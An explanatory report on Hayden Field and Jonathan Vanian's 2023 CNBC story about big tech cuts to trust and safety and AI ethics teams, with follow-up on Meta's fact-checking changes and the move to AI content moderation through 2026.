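# Hayden Field's 2023 CNBC reporting on cuts to trust and safety and AI ethics teams

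## The teams and the first cuts, 2022 to spring 2023

On 26 May 2023 the American business news outlet CNBC published a report by Hayden Field and Jonathan Vanian on layoffs of people who work to keep large technology companies' products from doing harm. According to Nieman Lab (2023), a Harvard site that covers journalism, CNBC reported that Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Twitter had all made deep cuts to their trust and safety and ethics teams to save money. The report came late in a series of such cuts. Companies had hired heavily for this work in the years after 2016, and from September 2022 several of them began to reverse part of that hiring.

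### What the two kinds of team do

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff and contractors who write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, fraud, hate speech and misinformation. Its best-known part is content moderation, which means reviewing users' posts and removing, labelling or limiting those that break the rules. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *About Us* page also includes people who deal with financial fraud, process law enforcement requests and build software to apply the rules automatically. It puts the profession at more than 100,000 people worldwide.

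Much of the moderation itself happens outside the companies. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes a system that relies on firms in lower-wage countries, where a typical moderator reviews hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each decision. A platform can therefore lose much of its moderation without laying off any of its own employees.

A responsible AI team, or AI ethics team, looks for harms such as bias or misuse in a company's AI systems and advises on fixes. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Cutting Down on Ethics*, drawing on the Financial Times, describes such teams as advisers on the safety of consumer products, often attached to legal compliance. Trust and safety workers mainly judge users' conduct, such as whether someone may post a certain picture, while responsible AI workers judge whether the company's own image generator should be able to make that picture,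 ideally before the generator reaches the public. The two jobs overlap in practice, and some companies put their AI ethics people inside trust and safety. The biggest platforms had thousands of trust and safety workers, while the AI ethics teams in this section had a few dozen members at most.

### Why companies built them

Trust and safety teams are much older than AI ethics teams. Blackwell finds that the term "trust and safety" was in use by 1999, with the auction site eBay an early adopter, and attributes the field's growth partly to a 1998 American copyright statute that required online companies to set up formal procedures for handling infringing material. Citron and Waldman (2026) write in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan note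 in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that companies kept their internal rules and enforcement largely confidential, partly to protect staff and partly to avoid teaching abusers how to evade the rules.

The 2016 American election led platforms to expand trust and safety work they were already doing. Russian propagandists had used Facebook during the campaign, and in late 2017 lawmakers questioned Facebook, Twitter and Google about their failure to notice. Fox Business' *Facebook Profit Jumps 79%* reported that week that Facebook planned to double the number of employees and contractors handling safety and security to 20,000 by the end of 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned investors that the spending would "significantly impact our profitability". SC Media reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, testified the following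 year that the company had reached 20,000. A former Twitter employee wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that the expansion was also a response to critics who accused Twitter and Facebook of speeding the 2017 genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar by failing to curb hate speech. By the time of the layoffs, Meta said it had more than 40,000 people working on safety and security, but it would not say how many of them it was laying off, according to KQED's *With Mass Social Media Layoffs, Researchers Warn of Rise in Hate Speech*.

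AI ethics teams grew out of the same loss of public trust. Companies published principles, hired social scientists and released toolkits for checking whether software treats different groups of people fairly. Critics soon called this "ethics washing", meaning a show of concern that doesn't change the products.

### Responsibility without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what the work was like. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Its account is less cynical than the ethics-washing charge, but still discouraging. Product teams were mostly friendly, but few ethics workers had the authority to require a change to a product, so they had to persuade people one at a time.

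Ethics teams relied on persuasion, and launch schedules were their first obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money for a fairness test or a better dataset, and leadership set launch dates with investors in mind. A former engineer recalled that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team when it stood in the way of a launch. Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changes were hardest to make. One interviewee very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help product teams make a better product.

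Measurement was another problem, because companies reward staff for improving figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics work rarely produces any. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement described having to show that the company would lose more money by not throttling its platform than by throttling it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Frequent reorganisations did less visible damage. They moved staff between teams without dismissing them, and gave the intern three bosses in three months. Someone who gets things done through acquaintance and goodwill can keep their job in a reshuffle but lose the means of doing it. This matters for 2022 and 2023 because companies defended several of their changes by pointing out that most of the people still worked there.

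The insecurity was also personal. One man who had founded his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistle-blower and saw no protection for himself if he did. Many interviewees brought up Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whose 2020 departure from Google, after a paper critical of large language models, had made headlines.

The 25 interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, often citing non-disclosure agreements. A few interviewees described a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, with a committee to approve sensitive uses, and they usually liked this more formal process. But when the researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms, six answered and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend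 to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, report similar experiences among trust and safety staff. They interviewed 47 between June 2023 and July 2024, and heard repeatedly that colleagues saw them as a cost or as blockers of new products. The layoffs had already started by then, which may have affected the answers.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The best-documented closure was at Microsoft. The technology newsletter Platformer published the main account, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, in March 2023. The article is based on interviews with current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting.

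Microsoft had, and kept, an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. The ethics and society team showed designers and engineers how to apply those rules to products, and made up rules where none existed. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt someone. The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Its last big project was studying the risk of putting technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into Microsoft's products.

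In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained on the recorded call that pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. Montgomery said he did not think he would, because the pressures were the same. He denied that the team was finished: "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Its work would move from a central hub into the product teams.

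The seven who stayed found the team too small to carry out its plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months later, Montgomery called them to an online meeting where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text with an OpenAI system, before Microsoft launched it. The team warned in a memo that a prompt with little more than an artist's name and a medium produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works", threatening artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's reputation. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's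 concerns. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made other changes. Either way, the team could identify a problem and suggest remedies, but somebody else chose among them, much as Ali and colleagues describe.

Microsoft replied that its investment in responsible AI was increasing. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quotes a spokesperson saying that over six years the company had added people to its product teams to see that they followed its principles, and had enlarged the Office of Responsible AI. On 1 May, in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Microsoft reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a broader job. The company said the final closure had affected seven people. A year later it reported 400 people, more than half of them full time, according to Bloomberg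 Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The additions included existing employees as well as new hires.

These figures show that Microsoft still employed people to work on AI ethics. They are less useful for judging whether the work had grown by early 2023, because the May post gives no earlier total to compare with the 350. Nor do they show whether an ethics specialist inside a product team can still delay that team's launch. Ethics workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* wanted to be involved earlier in a design, which joining the product team might allow. But they also found that product managers held the power, and those managers would now be their close colleagues. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had once embedded ethical principles across the organisation, and that the arrangement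 was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

### Meta and Twitter

Meta had made a similar change six months earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, founded in 2018. The team had around two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, who worked with outside experts and users to find possible harms in new products. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, gives as context the company's first fall in revenue since it went public. Taylor also reports that Meta said most members would get other roles but did not guarantee this for all, so the change was largely a reorganisation, with some job losses possible.

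Twitter's cuts were much larger. Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion in October 2022 and immediately dismissed about half the workforce, including, according to Blackwell, nearly a third of the trust and safety team. Within his first week, he cut the ethical AI team, which had been studying political bias in Twitter's systems. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reports that the team's members had expected this and rushed to publish months of research beforehand. In January 2023, Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for Asia-Pacific and staff who worked on misinformation policy. Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, reports that Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, confirmed several cuts but disputed some of the areas named, and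 said Twitter had added staff to handle appeals. By then, roughly 5,000 of Twitter's 7,500 employees had left.

"Nearly a third" describes only the first layoffs, so it probably understates what trust and safety lost over the whole period. Yoel Roth, who had led much of the work, told Poynter (2023) that of the roughly 200 people who had reported to him directly or indirectly, a "vanishingly small number" remained by June. His count includes everyone who left, whether or not they were laid off, and he was speaking as a critic of the new management. Blackwell also cites research that found the average share of hate speech on Twitter quadrupled in the weeks after the takeover. However, Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, so the rise is poor evidence for the effect of staffing alone. More cuts followed after Twitter became X.

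### What the press had reported by April 2023

NBC News described a pattern of cuts in February, before Field and Vanian did, and its coverage was distinctive in looking beyond the companies' own payrolls. PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink ‘Trust & Safety’ Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023), a summary of that reporting, mentions hundreds of lost moderation jobs, including 200 at Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa, and a cut of at least a third at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. According to the same reporting, job advertisements on Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title were down 70% in January 2023 from a year before. That is a striking drop, but without figures for technology hiring as a whole, it is hard to say how much of it was specific to this work.

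On 29 March the Financial Times covered cuts to AI ethics teams at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter in one story. Many of the individual cuts were already public, but the story added a comparison between the companies and a sense of scale. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* summarised the losses as dozens of people out of tens of thousands laid off, though dozens can be a large loss for teams this small. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called the number of responsible AI staff losing their jobs "shocking" at a time when companies arguably needed them more than ever.

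Fortune published Bove's article the same day, with the companies' responses. Google called the claims about it "inaccurate" and said it was still investing in responsible AI. Meta said most of the Responsible Innovation staff were still at the company and working with product teams. Microsoft said it had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics. None of these responses included before-and-after headcounts.

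CNN treated the cuts to trust and safety and AI ethics teams as one story and asked why companies were cutting both. Duffy (2023), in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, spoke to former employees of Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming service, which had just laid off people in both areas. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) later reported, also citing former employees, that Twitch had lost about 15% of the staff who monitored abuse. One of Duffy's sources thought Twitch felt able to make the cuts because it had recently bought more outside moderation. Contractors can handle complaints, but they are less useful for deciding what the rules should be.

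Duffy's interviewees gave several explanations for the cuts. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said Twitter's example had "provided cover" for other companies. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, suspected chief executives had tired of paying for safety teams and getting criticised anyway. Jevin West, of the University of Washington, thought companies racing to build AI did not want anyone slowing them down.

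West's explanation fits Microsoft better than Meta or Twitter. Meta closed its team in September 2022 and Musk dismissed Twitter's in early November, before ChatGPT's release at the end of that month set off the race in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Falling revenue and a new owner are enough to explain those two cuts. The evidence for the AI race is much stronger at Microsoft, because Montgomery, who was breaking up the team, told its members that the race was the reason.

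## What Field and Vanian reported in May 2023

Hayden Field had worked at CNBC for about a month when the report came out. She had covered AI at Protocol, a technology news site, and was writing for Morning Brew's Emerging Tech Brew when CNBC hired her to start on 24 April 2023 (Roush, 2023, *CNBC hires Field to cover tech*). After two years there, she became senior AI reporter at The Verge (Roush, 2025, *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter*).

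The one substantial piece of news in Field's report with Jonathan Vanian was that Meta had abandoned a new fact-checking tool during its layoffs. The two reporters also gathered figures for cuts at Meta, Google, Twitter, Amazon and Microsoft. Other outlets had already published many of these figures.

### The cancelled fact-checking tool

Meta was building a way for vetted experts and outside fact-checkers, such as Reuters and the Associated Press, to add comments at the top of questionable articles on Facebook. According to TheWrap's *Meta Layoffs Halt Development on Facebook Fact-Checking Project (Report)*, the project was about six months old when Meta stopped it, and was still in testing early in 2023. Denzer's *Meta's latest cuts include security & moderation layoffs* adds that executives had at first supported it.

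Meta already used third-party fact-checking, in which outside news or fact-checking organisations rate or comment on claims posted on a platform. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reported more than 80 partners, who rated the accuracy of posts in over 60 languages. The company had put warnings on more than 190 million pieces of COVID-related content that these partners had rated false, partly false, altered or missing context. The new tool would have let a fact-checker explain the problem directly to readers, above the article.

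When Meta cancelled the tool, Facebook's users lost a planned improvement, but the older fact-checking programme stayed in place. Meta's *Our approach to elections* (2023) still listed nearly 100 partners that November, though Meta later ended the programme in the United States. Some later accounts imply that Meta had already launched the tool. *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, a guide from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes it as "used by third-party fact checkers".

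Field and Vanian relied on three people familiar with the matter, who asked CNBC not to name them because of confidentiality agreements. Three sources are decent support for a simple fact like whether a project stopped. Neowin's *Meta layoffs affected the teams that were fighting fake news on Facebook* reports them as saying that the layoffs hit engineers working on the feature, which connects the cancellation to the job cuts by more than timing. Many prototypes with executive support never ship, and without test results nobody outside Meta can say how much misinformation this tool would have slowed.

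Meta did not comment on the project. Denzer quotes only a general statement that the company continued "to invest in teams and technologies to protect our community".

### Cuts at five companies

AdExchanger's *Big Tech’s Cost-Cutting Slashes AI Ethics, Trust And Safety*, a news round-up for the online advertising trade, listed the report's figures by company. AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past* quoted several of the report's sentences, including some of the attributions. The table combines the two and adds earlier coverage where it exists.

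| Company | Cuts in AdExchanger's summary | Origin of the figure, or earlier coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 21,000 jobs across the company | Company announcements |
| Meta | The team building the fact-checking tool | Field and Vanian's three sources |
| Meta | 200 content moderators | An earlier report |
| Meta | 16 members of Instagram's well-being group and more than 100 people working on platform integrity | Filings with the US Department of Labor |
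| Google | A third of a unit working against misinformation, radicalisation and censorship | NBC News coverage, February 2023 |
| Twitter | Ethical AI team cut from 17 people to one; 15% of trust and safety staff | Earlier reports on the November 2022 layoffs |
| Amazon | An ethical AI team reduced by an unstated number; 50 positions dealing with abuse and illegal behaviour on Twitch | Bloomberg Law, April 2023, on similar cuts at Twitch |
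| Microsoft | All 30 members of the ethics and society team | Platformer, March 2023, with different numbers |

Field and Vanian mostly collected other people's findings, apart from their reporting on the fact-checking tool and possibly the Labor Department filings, if they went through those themselves. The collection was still useful, because someone who had read about Google in February and Twitch in April might not have connected the two. However, the Financial Times and CNN had already drawn similar comparisons that spring.

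Two entries in AdExchanger's summary need correcting, though the errors may not have come from CNBC. The Microsoft team had 30 people at its peak, but Gizmodo and Platformer both reported that only seven were left when Microsoft closed it, so the company did not dismiss 30 people at once. Only some of Meta's 21,000 job cuts belong to 2023. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). More than half of the total therefore came before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022.

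AdExchanger wrote that Meta "laid off" the 200 moderators, but CNBC wrote that Meta had reportedly ended their contracts in early January. The number and month match job losses in Nairobi at Sama, the contractor that ran Meta's moderation hub for east Africa. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023), drawing on a Financial Times story of 10 January, puts those losses at about 200. Sama said it was giving up moderation to concentrate on labelling data, and a new contractor was to take over the work. But in a statement to TIME, Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal campaign group supporting a former moderator's lawsuit against Meta and Sama, accused Meta of dropping Sama just as moderators were organising for better conditions. She also said, citing workers, that base pay at the new contractor was about half of Sama's.

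If these are the 200 people in the CNBC report, Meta planned to replace them and risked losing their experience. The Nairobi office had reviewed posts from the region, including some about the civil conflict in Ethiopia, and new moderators would need time to learn to judge such posts.

Life After Hate, an American group that works against violent extremism, said the Google unit was Jigsaw. A cut there would mostly slow the development of moderation tools. YouTube, which Google also owns, lost people who decided the rules. In *Combating Disinformation Wanes at Social Media Giants*, a New York Times story of 14 February, Myers and Grant (2023) reported that YouTube had reduced its small team of misinformation policy experts in January. One of their sources said this left one person in charge of misinformation policy worldwide.

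If the 50 positions cut at Twitch are the same as the 15% of abuse-monitoring staff in Bloomberg Law's April story, Twitch had about 330 people doing this work before the cut and 280 afterwards. Fortune (2024) reports that Twitch cut over 400 jobs in 2023, so the 50 were at most one in eight of them. Twitch also closed a new team that monitored the ethics of its AI work, which may be the team AdExchanger lists under Amazon.

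Twitter's 15% figure depends heavily on the date and on who is counted. Blackwell puts the cut in the first layoffs at nearly a third, and Life After Hate cites reporting that the trust and safety team eventually shrank from around 230 people to around 20.

### How much capacity Meta lost

A company's safety capacity, or its ability to prevent harm, depends on skills, tools and authority as well as headcount. Job cuts are easily read as a measure of lost capacity, as when the Shorenstein Center repeats a statement that Meta's layoffs "had an outsized effect on the company's Trust & Safety work". Meta is a good case for testing that reading because figures are available for both the safety jobs it cut and its total number of safety workers.

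The two counts from the filings add up to at least 116 employees, or about 0.6% of the 21,000 job cuts. Adding the 200 contract moderators brings the total to at least 316, only about 0.8% of the roughly 40,000 people Meta later said were working on safety and security.

An outsized effect on headcount would require far more safety job cuts than the 116 in the filings. The 11,000 people Meta laid off in November 2022 were 13% of its workforce, so it had about 85,000 employees at the time, and 21,000 cuts amounted to about a quarter of them. For 116 people to be more than a quarter of Meta's safety employees, it would have needed fewer than about 470 of them before the cuts. That is hard to believe, since Meta claimed 40,000 safety workers, even if most of them worked for contractors. Either the filings missed most of the safety employees who left, or trust and safety lost a smaller share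 of its people than the rest of Meta did.

The filings probably missed many safety workers. American employers have to give official notice of large layoffs, but these notices leave out staff abroad. Talley and Zhang (2023), in *Which teams at Meta were most affected by the 2022 layoffs?*, found 2,746 people in Meta's California notices for the November round, about a quarter of the worldwide total. These people were spread across 709 teams, and a safety worker could easily be on a team with an uninformative name. Only one came from the Instagram Well-being Group, so CNBC's "at least 16" presumably came mostly from other notices.

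Counting layoffs also gives every job equal weight. Cutting a few people at YouTube left one person handling a worldwide policy. A former Twitch employee told Duffy that safety staff there had begun to plan ahead instead of only reacting to problems, for instance by rewriting policies so that users could understand them. Dismissing the engineers on one project, such as the fact-checking tool, can deprive every Facebook user of the result.

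Meta's total of 40,000 is difficult to check. Facebook announced it in September 2021, more than a year before the first mass layoff. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reports that, according to a spokesman, the total included outside contractors who moderate content. Meta repeated "over 40,000" to KQED after the November 2022 cuts. It said "around 40,000" a year later and again in its September 2024 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Meta, 2024).

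Meta cut about a quarter of its jobs but reported a safety workforce of around 40,000 both before and after. It may have protected that workforce, replaced employees with contractors, or rounded the figure. Rounding alone could explain it, because losing all 316 Meta safety jobs in the CNBC report would still leave "around 40,000". *U.S. heads into post-truth election as platforms shun arbiter role* (Edgerton, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a Meta spokesperson described the figure as up from about 35,000 in 2020. Meta had reached 40,000 before the layoffs began, so that increase doesn't show that the safety workforce grew during them.

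Spending figures give some support to Meta's side. In September 2021 the company said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, and by November 2023 the total was more than $20 billion. That suggests it spent about $7 billion in a little over two years, a faster rate than before. But the totals are coarse (Meta was still saying "more than $20 billion" ten months later) and cover technology as well as staff. More recently, Meta's election page has opened with a total of over $30 billion in a decade.

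### Katie Harbath's objection

Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, had objected to this kind of inference in February, after Myers and Grant's story used YouTube's cuts as an example of social media companies retreating from the fight against misinformation. In *One Click Deeper*, an issue of her newsletter published the day after the story, she complained that the paper had drawn "a simple conclusion" from only part of the evidence. She pointed out that teams still existed, even at Twitter. But she also worried that the layoffs would make 2024 harder for the companies, with elections due in the United States, India, Indonesia, Mexico and dozens of other countries.

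Her objection applies to parts of the CNBC report. Nearly all the figures that other outlets took from it are counts of people leaving. Few show how many remained, and none includes new hires. The figures show that the companies cut safety work, but not how much of it the companies could still do.

The objection is weaker against figures that are already proportions. Losing a third of its staff is serious for Jigsaw, whatever happened elsewhere at Google. The objection does not apply to the report that Meta cancelled a fact-checking tool, because that claim does not depend on a wider sample. It also seems a little unfair to reporters. Meta had declined to tell KQED how many safety staff it was laying off, and when a company withholds those numbers, journalists have only a subset to work from.

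### Whether the AI race caused the cuts

Field and Vanian connected the layoffs only loosely with AI. In the sentence that AlterNet quotes, the cuts "come at a time" of increased cyberbullying, while misinformation and violent content meet "the exploding use of artificial intelligence". This sentence correctly describes the cuts and the spread of AI as coinciding, since companies were releasing generative AI in the same months they were cutting these teams.

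The timing of the cuts is concerning whatever caused them, because AI can produce more material for moderators to review just as there are fewer moderators. But there was little early evidence of harm. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Edgerton in January 2024 that AI-generated content had not yet had much visible effect on the flow of disinformation, partly because people had quickly debunked the best-known fakes, though he expected that to change.

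General cost-cutting explains a good deal of the cuts to trust and safety and AI ethics teams. According to the Associated Press' *Tech layoffs are piling up* (2023), Amazon, Google and Microsoft announced about 40,000 job cuts between them in January 2023, after a hiring spree that had left most technology companies far larger than three years earlier. When a company shrinks everywhere, its safety teams will probably shrink too. Jevin West suggested to CNN that companies racing to build AI did not want these teams slowing them down, but that explanation needs more evidence. The one-sentence summary of the CNBC report that Nieman Lab printed mentions cost cuts but not an AI race.

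Duffy reported that Zuckerberg gave a more specific explanation. He wanted Meta to return to "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", which would threaten policy specialists' jobs even without an AI race. Edgerton also cites political pressure, since Republicans in Congress were investigating researchers and officials who had flagged disinformation to the platforms.

Meta's layoff notices also fit poorly with the idea that it was cutting safety staff to build AI faster. Talley and Zhang found that AI Systems and Accelerated Platforms lost more engineers than any other team in the November 2022 California notices, with 14. Their *Meta Apr 2023 Layoffs* reports that AI teams still made up 6% of the Californians affected in the next spring's round. The explanation could still be right, since a company can drop some AI projects while speeding up others.

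The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, cited the same figures but gave a different cause. In *Big Tech Companies Cut Ethics And Safety Staff Following Section 230 Ruling*, it blamed two Supreme Court rulings that largely preserved platforms' legal protection from liability for what users post. The court issued those rulings on 18 May 2023, months after most of the cuts.

Microsoft is the only one of the five companies for which there is direct evidence that the AI race was a cause of the cuts. That evidence is Montgomery's recorded remarks to the team he was breaking up. Making a similar case against Meta or Google would require a similar internal account, or figures showing that safety staff lost their jobs at a higher rate than colleagues in comparable roles.

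## What happened to these teams after the report

Companies rarely published their safety headcounts, but Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could demand them. In June 2023 it required Twitter (renamed X the next month) to explain what it was doing about online hate, under the country's Online Safety Act. The regulator published the answers in January 2024.

### X's answers to the Australian regulator

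eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* covers the period from Musk's takeover in October 2022 to the end of May 2023. Over those seven months, X's trust and safety staff worldwide, contractors included, fell by 30%. Contract moderators fell by only 12%, but moderators whom X employed directly fell by 52%, and safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55.

The gap between those percentages explains much of the disagreement over Twitter's losses. Someone counting all trust and safety staff, including contractors, would find that nearly a third had gone, while Yoel Roth, counting the people who used to report to him, found hardly anyone left. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had reduced the whole company from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500, which is also a cut of about 80%, so the cut in engineers may not have targeted safety work in particular.

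X also had to disclose that it took 20% longer than before the takeover to respond to users' reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer for reports about direct messages. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's safety capacity fell along with its staff. The layoffs may not fully explain the delays, because X had also reinstated thousands of banned users, which could have given the remaining staff more work. X said it gave these accounts no extra scrutiny. It reported just over 6,000 reinstatements, which eSafety understood to cover Australia alone. Media reports put the worldwide total above 62,000.

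X made further cuts after the period these figures cover. In September 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that X was cutting about half of the global team that worked against disinformation and election fraud. Marketing Brew's *X lays off half of its election integrity staffers* notes that X had said about a month earlier that it was expanding its safety and elections teams. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, gave the same assurance in a Financial Times profile published the week the cuts were reported. Researchers noticed that week that X had also removed a feature for reporting political misinformation, so a later fall in user reports would have been poor evidence that there was less misinformation.

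### Meta's American fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, the programme that its cancelled tool would have improved. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated that April, describes the system that remained in other countries. When a fact-checker rates a post false or altered, Meta adds a notice to the post and to near-identical copies, and shows them to far fewer people. It also rejects advertisements with the same content and restricts accounts that keep sharing such posts, which can lose their advertising income.

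The American replacement is Community Notes, a system that X already used. Volunteers write notes to appear under misleading posts, and Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta does not reduce the reach of posts with notes, so the change ended that penalty as well as the work of professional fact-checkers. Meta's layoff figures do not include the fact-checkers, who worked for other organisations. The change may still have affected American users more than most of the job cuts in the CNBC report.

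In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It also suggested that its work with traditional fact-checkers could end, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. Meta reported that the American system had more than 1.4 million contributors, who had written over 50,000 notes in a year and a half. More than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July.

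Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, is unimpressed by these numbers, which amount to one published note for every 28 contributors. He allows that there may be innocent explanations, since most members of any volunteer scheme do very little and the requirement for agreement blocks most drafts. On X, only about a tenth of notes get published. But he worries that people will stop writing notes if nobody sees them.

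The share of false posts that get notes is a better test than the number of people who see notes, because a few notes on very popular posts could reach 200 million people while most false posts had none. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That is a narrow sample, and volunteers may have added notes to false posts that the website missed. Even so, most false posts would still lack a note if the true share were several times higher.

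### TikTok's repeated cuts

TikTok was not among the five companies in the 2023 report. It laid off at least a dozen people in Singapore in February 2025, and that August it announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in London. Another global round of layoffs followed in July 2026. AsiaOne's *TikTok lays off staff in Singapore amid global restructuring* (2026) put the trust and safety jobs lost in Singapore at about 20, citing an employee who had kept her job. In August TikTok said it would close its Nashville office, with 250 layoffs affecting moderation staff, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026), which cited a New York Times story.

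The headline figure of 300 may understate TikTok's job cuts in Dublin. Fletcher (2026), in *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, reported on 1 July that the company also planned to create new roles. The Irish Times later reported, in *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026), that there would be 320 new posts and that about 300 workers would still leave overall. If 300 is the net loss, as "overall" suggests, TikTok was removing about 620 existing jobs. These figures don't show how many of the people leaving were moderators, or whether the new staff would do similar work.

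TikTok has not blamed AI for the 2026 cuts. A spokesperson told The Straits Times that the company was "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs", though it also promised to keep using the latest technology for safety (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a broader shift towards moderation that relies on AI first.

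According to Elton, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The remainder could be more than five million videos. The percentage covers only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones stayed up. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, said human moderators were there to catch what the software missed, including terrorist material and child sexual exploitation. Such cases may account for a large share of the harm even if they are a small share of removals.

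### AI moderation at Meta

Meta has been more open about replacing people. In March 2026 it announced that it would hand more of its content enforcement to advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Accenture was one of the firms that had supplied moderators, and Meta had built the new tools on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

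Meta reported that in one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's early results also showed the AI finding 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The company said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. It had previously covered about 80 languages.

By June, AI was already doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The word "staff" in that headline is a mistake. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) explains that the Financial Times had reported a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year. Reviewers would lose fewer than 90% of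 their jobs if AI took the quickest cases and left them the slow ones.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from several Meta employees, who said that mass layoffs had accompanied the move to AI. One described "skeleton teams". *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's sentence, which says some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says some teams had kept half or two-thirds. In a team of 30, the worst cut would leave 10 people under the first version and 15 under the second. Heer's version is safer because it reproduces the original wording.

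The employees also said the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users had more trouble getting these mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more violations. These gains are modest and far smaller than those it announced in March, which suggests that Meta had picked some of its best examples then.

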